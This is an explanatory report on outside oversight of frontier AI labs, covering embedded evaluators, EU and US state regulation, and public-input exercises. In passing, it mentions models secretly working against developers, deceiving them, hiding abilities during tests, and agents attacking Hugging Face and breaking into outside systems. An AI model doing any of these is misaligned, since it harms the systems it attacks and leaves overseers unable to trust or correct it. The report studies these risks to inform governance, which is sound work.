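### Why outsiders rarely stop anything

Outside evaluators usually have little time, so they can miss rare failures. If a model did something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks, a tester would have only about an 11 per cent chance of seeing it in 122 independent runs. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would happen about 1,000 times a day. More runs would help, but Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says tests are also getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

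Outside evaluators often depend on the developer for access and sometimes for money. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that people who do this work shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR refuses payment for such work but still needs the company to give it access.

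In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whether or not they are right, the firings might make other employees hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem.

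Companies also influence what evaluators can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after both had promised evaluators independence. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it wants only to remove confidential information.

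A METR report on Anthropic shows why this is difficult to settle. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed a lot from the public version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. The second reason is serious, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the missing material included some of the findings that most affected its conclusions about risk. Readers can't check those findings and have to trust METR on them.

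### Evaluators with desks at the companies

In September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in "embedded" outside evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic started first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has six people and that Anthropic can still make METR remove certain sensitive findings.

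OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each of which has a particular job:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.
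- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Critics say the programme isn't what Altman promised. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, thinks only two of the four evaluators can talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. At least one evaluator, Apollo, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to give evaluators more access over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees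 that the programme falls short of the pledge.

Apollo Research won the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to show it something important, Apollo can at least warn readers that its conclusions are incomplete.

These arrangements could catch problems that a short test before release would miss, because the evaluators can watch a model during training. They could also help with dangers that never reach customers, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the pledges don't give evaluators the power to refuse.

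### What the EU can order

The European Union's AI Act gives foreign governments power over American developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and to test the models itself. It can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

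A withdrawal order from the Commission would apply only in Europe, but a company might fix a model everywhere rather than lose so many customers. AISI and METR have no comparable power, so they have to rely on persuasion.

But the Act generally doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The worst incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, and some involved models that no customer could use. If a security agency kept its best model to itself, the Commission would have even less to examine.

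By early December, the Commission had held these powers for only four months. Companies and their evaluators initiated the fixes and delays of 2026 described above without an order from the Commission. EU competition cases against technology companies have often taken years, so little visible action in the first few months doesn't show that the powers will be useless. But if an AI case took that long, the developer might have replaced the model before it ended.

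### Whether allied institutes are really outsiders

Supporters of security-led development can argue that security institutions already provide much of this scrutiny. AISI changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, and it tests models for hacking and weapons risks. Companies let it switch off their filters because they consider it a trusted partner. The Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic spying agency, helped review the Medicare breach. On this view, allied security institutions can provide a second opinion, and giving more countries or the public a role would only add risk.

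This is a good argument for having trusted allies do the most dangerous tests, since few other organisations could protect an unreleased model with its filters off. It is a weaker argument for leaving everything to them. The private non-profits METR and Redwood found faults in OpenAI's monitoring that the company says it has fixed, and a software maintainer with no official role stopped the most serious attack in AISI's exercise.

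Australia's membership in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance didn't get it an early warning either. Its defence minister, Richard Marles, met Altman in early September, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for weeks by then, but the government received no formal notice until about a week after the meeting. A legal duty to report the breach would have helped Marles more than a security clearance.

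## What public input changed

Members of the public can give their views when an AI company asks for them, and they can press politicians to regulate the company. Unlike some outside evaluators, they can't switch off a model's filters or read a lab's private transcripts. AI companies have asked for the public's views several times since 2023, mostly on how a chatbot should behave towards its users.

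### A constitution chosen by 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI. The model compares answers using a written list of principles, known as a constitution, and learns to prefer the answers that fit them best. Anthropic's staff chose the original principles. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested what would happen if the public chose them.

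Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The participants cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution couldn't give the model the means to do so.

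To become a rule, a statement needed strong support from two groups of voters, not just a simple majority overall. Polis sorted voters into these groups by their patterns of opinion, and one group was nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers multiplied together the two groups' rates of agreement with each statement and set a cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 95 per cent agreement in the larger group and 60 per cent in the smaller one would score 0.57 (0.95 × 0.6) and fall short, even though about 83 per cent of all voters would agree with it. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 per cent support in each.

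*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough questions to form one of the groups. Disabled people, for example, might be spread across both groups and lose every vote, although in this case the participants approved a rule about making answers accessible to people with disabilities.

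Huang and colleagues kept the most popular statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. About half of the ideas appeared in both lists. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more of its statements described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It also more often answered factual questions that some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Yet the public's model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give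 any.

Human raters also compared how harmful the models were, but the result is unclear because Huang and colleagues label the score harmlessness in their text and harmfulness in their table. The first label would make Anthropic's version safer, and the second would make the public's version safer. The difference was small either way, since raters would have preferred one model about 53 per cent of the time.

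The experiment had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024, the company took a principle about respecting disability rights from the experiment and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, it published a much longer constitution that its own staff had written.

### OpenAI's exercise in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise on the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. An AI system then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

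People agreed with the AI system's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This figure may overstate how much they would like the written rules, because the system had already learned from data about human preferences. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used both AI and a researcher to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. The researcher realised that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal thoughts, a preference the AI had missed. Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its guidance on political content. OpenAI didn't check with the participants that the final proposals reflected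 what they had meant.

The public had the least influence over the most important rules. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, and OpenAI says it is less likely to change the rules near the top, which customers can't override. OpenAI's reason is that the participants judged each answer separately, so they had no cause to consider whether a more permissive rule would let someone manipulate millions of voters.

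Both companies have continued to ask for the public's views. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in such exercises. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* asked people to send in their hardest questions about AI and promised to report what the company did about them. Anthropic had already surveyed 81,000 of its users in 159 countries and 52,000 Americans in its national poll. But the announcement doesn't give any of these people a say in a particular decision.

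None of these exercises settled whether to release a model, how to protect its weights or how fast to build the next one. Ranking four of the model's answers didn't let participants say that OpenAI shouldn't have built it.

Citizens' panels allow more discussion but haven't had more power. In early 2024, when Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, it brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act the previous December, so the panel could advise only on what should come next.

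### State laws

American state legislatures have had more effect. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of each new model. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation.

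New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Neither law lets the state block a release, although legislators in both states had voted for a stronger rule. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, and the original New York bill, passed in 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. AI companies lobbied against both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's, saying it focused on the largest models and ignored whether people were using them for anything risky. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban from New York's.

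SB 53 has probably changed what companies publish more than what they build. Many large developers had already promised safety frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul, so the main difference is that California can now fine a company for violating its own framework. Reports attribute OpenAI's delays in 2026 to the company's own tests and accidents, not to the law.

The duty to report incidents under SB 53 also has a gap, because a loss of control counts as a serious incident only if it kills or injures someone. A company whose agent broke into another firm's computers might therefore not have to report the break-in, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

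States may struggle to close such gaps. TVW, Washington State's public affairs broadcaster, reports that President Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI.

### Lobbyists, employees and voters

Laws can reflect companies' influence as well as what the public wants. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress.

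Supporters of regulation also have corporate money. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules. According to TVW, some sceptics think warnings of catastrophe could lead to rules that favour large AI companies over smaller competitors. A safety campaign funded by an AI company is therefore weak evidence of public demand. The polls are better evidence because most respondents want safety rules, regardless of who is advertising.

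More than 1,300 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter asking Washington to prepare for slower automation of AI research. They know more about the technology than typical voters do and, unlike lobbyists, were not protecting their employers' profits, since a slowdown could reduce the value of any shares they own in those companies. The companies would also struggle to replace so many people. Amodei called for a slower pace two months later, but AI agents had attacked outside systems that summer, so it is hard to tell how much the letter influenced him. The White House accord that followed set no limit on pace.

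In November, Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. Wiblin, who wants Congress to act on AI, thinks it was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against the Republicans. Even if every Democrat supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republicans in the House.

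Congress could get around the veto by adding AI rules to bills that a president finds hard to reject, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests funding CAISI, the government's testing centre, this way. He also thinks there may be enough support in both parties to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. The new members take their seats in January 2027, so the election hasn't yet changed any safety decision.

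Wiblin thinks two events did the most to build support in Congress: the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned in September that AI could kill everyone. The public knew about them because Hugging Face disclosed the attack and Coxon spoke openly. If a security agency had been running both labs, it could have kept voters from learning of these dangers by classifying the attack and forbidding Coxon to discuss his work.

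### Evidence from rivers, dams and waste dumps

No AI company has let citizens decide whether to release a frontier model, so evidence about the effect of giving the public real power has to come from other fields. Environmental agencies have involved the public in their decisions for decades, and researchers can compare hundreds of those decisions.

Rose, Newig and Jager (2025), in *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, analysed 303 cases from 23 democracies, drawn from a database of 305 published case studies that Newig's group had assembled. Public involvement ranged from heavy to almost none. Three researchers read each case separately and scored the decision from −4 (the worst possible result for the environment) to 4 (the best), with zero meaning that things would continue as before. A plan to restore a short stretch of London's River Brent,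 which ran through a concrete channel, scored 2.6.

The table shows how much the score changed when one feature of a process increased by one standard deviation and the other measured features stayed the same. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a case and the average. Short-term problems are ones people could fix fairly quickly, such as some air pollution, while long-term problems would last for decades.

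| Feature of the process | All cases | Short-term problems | Long-term problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reasoned discussion among participants | +0.31 | +0.20 | +0.53 |
| More power for participants | +0.18 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| More participants speaking for conservation | +0.19 | +0.28 | No clear effect |
| More participants speaking for economic development | −0.18 | −0.24 | No clear effect |
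| More individual citizens taking part | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| An agency with stronger environmental aims | +0.28 | +0.28 | +0.30 |

For long-term problems, more discussion led to an improvement about a fifth as large as the one planned for the River Brent. Simply including more citizens made no clear difference. The estimated effect of giving participants more power was 0.22 for long-term problems, slightly higher than for all cases, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

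Rose and colleagues conclude that discussion is especially important for long-term problems, and the gap between 0.53 and 0.20 is consistent with that, though it could be due to chance. They found no sign that public involvement made long-term decisions more short-sighted, which some political scientists had feared.

An agency that already wants to protect a river may also be more willing to let people discuss it. Discussion and power still mattered after Rose and colleagues adjusted for the agency's aims, but there may have been other differences they couldn't measure. They also scored the decisions as written, without checking whether anyone carried them out.

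An earlier American review was more favourable but had a weaker design. *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (Beierle and Cayford, 2001) examined 239 cases of public involvement in environmental decisions. Of the cases with enough evidence to judge, 68 per cent scored high for improving the quality of the decision and 18 per cent scored low. But *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2000) had no matching set of decisions made without the public for comparison. A case could also score well partly because its participants believed they had improved the decision.

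These participants resembled the public socially and economically in only a quarter of cases. More than half of the cases used advisory committees, and most committees chose their members to represent interest groups or points of view. Small groups that looked for consensus were the best at resolving conflicts among their own members, but people they had left out sometimes got the decision changed later. A private agreement between an AI company and a few campaign groups could fail for the same reason.

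The US National Research Council also concluded that public participation is more likely to improve decisions than to make them worse, according to *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008). Scientists are usually the best people to analyse environmental effects, but residents may know things about a place that the scientists don't.

### When participation backfires

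The public can also block a safer option. In November 1978, 50.5 per cent of Austrian voters rejected the country's first nuclear power plant, which was already complete. Austria later built a coal-fired plant nearby to replace it. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mainly through air pollution.

Germany decided to close its reactors early after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, with wide public support. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced them was killing about 1,100 people a year. Opponents had reasons to want the reactors closed, including radioactive waste and the small risk of a catastrophe. But voters could make a similar mistake with AI if they blocked a well-tested model and people turned to a less carefully tested foreign one.

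A consultation can also make a decision look more democratic than it was. *A Model for Evaluating the Procedural and Effectiveness Dimensions of Public Participation*, a study of protected natural areas, warns that participation without shared power may only legitimise what officials have already decided. OpenAI wants its consultation to make the Model Spec more legitimate, but concedes that the process may not be legitimate enough because so many of its steps are automated. However, it published the participants' answers, so outsiders can compare them with later versions of the Model Spec.

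### How far these findings apply to AI

The AI companies' exercises largely lacked informed discussion and real power for participants, the features of participation most clearly linked to better environmental decisions. Anthropic's participants voted on one another's statements but didn't debate them, and OpenAI's participants ranked answers individually. Neither group could overrule the company. Surveying 52,000 people instead of 1,000 makes the results more precise, but it doesn't add discussion or give participants more power.

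Applying the environmental results to frontier AI is risky, though. About 95 per cent of Rose and colleagues' cases were regional or local. People living near a dam or a waste dump often know things that help officials decide, but they are much less likely to know whether a model hides its abilities during tests. The cases also took 45 months on average, and a frontier model would probably be obsolete by then. A panel could set rules in advance for a whole class of models, but it would need another way to respond to an emergency.

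Releasing a model is also like granting a permit for something that might cause harm later. Environmental decisions about possible future harm scored about 0.6 points lower than decisions about existing damage. Rose and colleagues suggest this may be because many of them were permits, which tend to allow some damage. They didn't test whether participation worked less well in those cases.

The AI decision most like their cases is whether to allow a new data centre. Residents know about the local water supply and will have to live with the noise. But if one town refuses, the company can build in another, and the models it trains there will be no safer.
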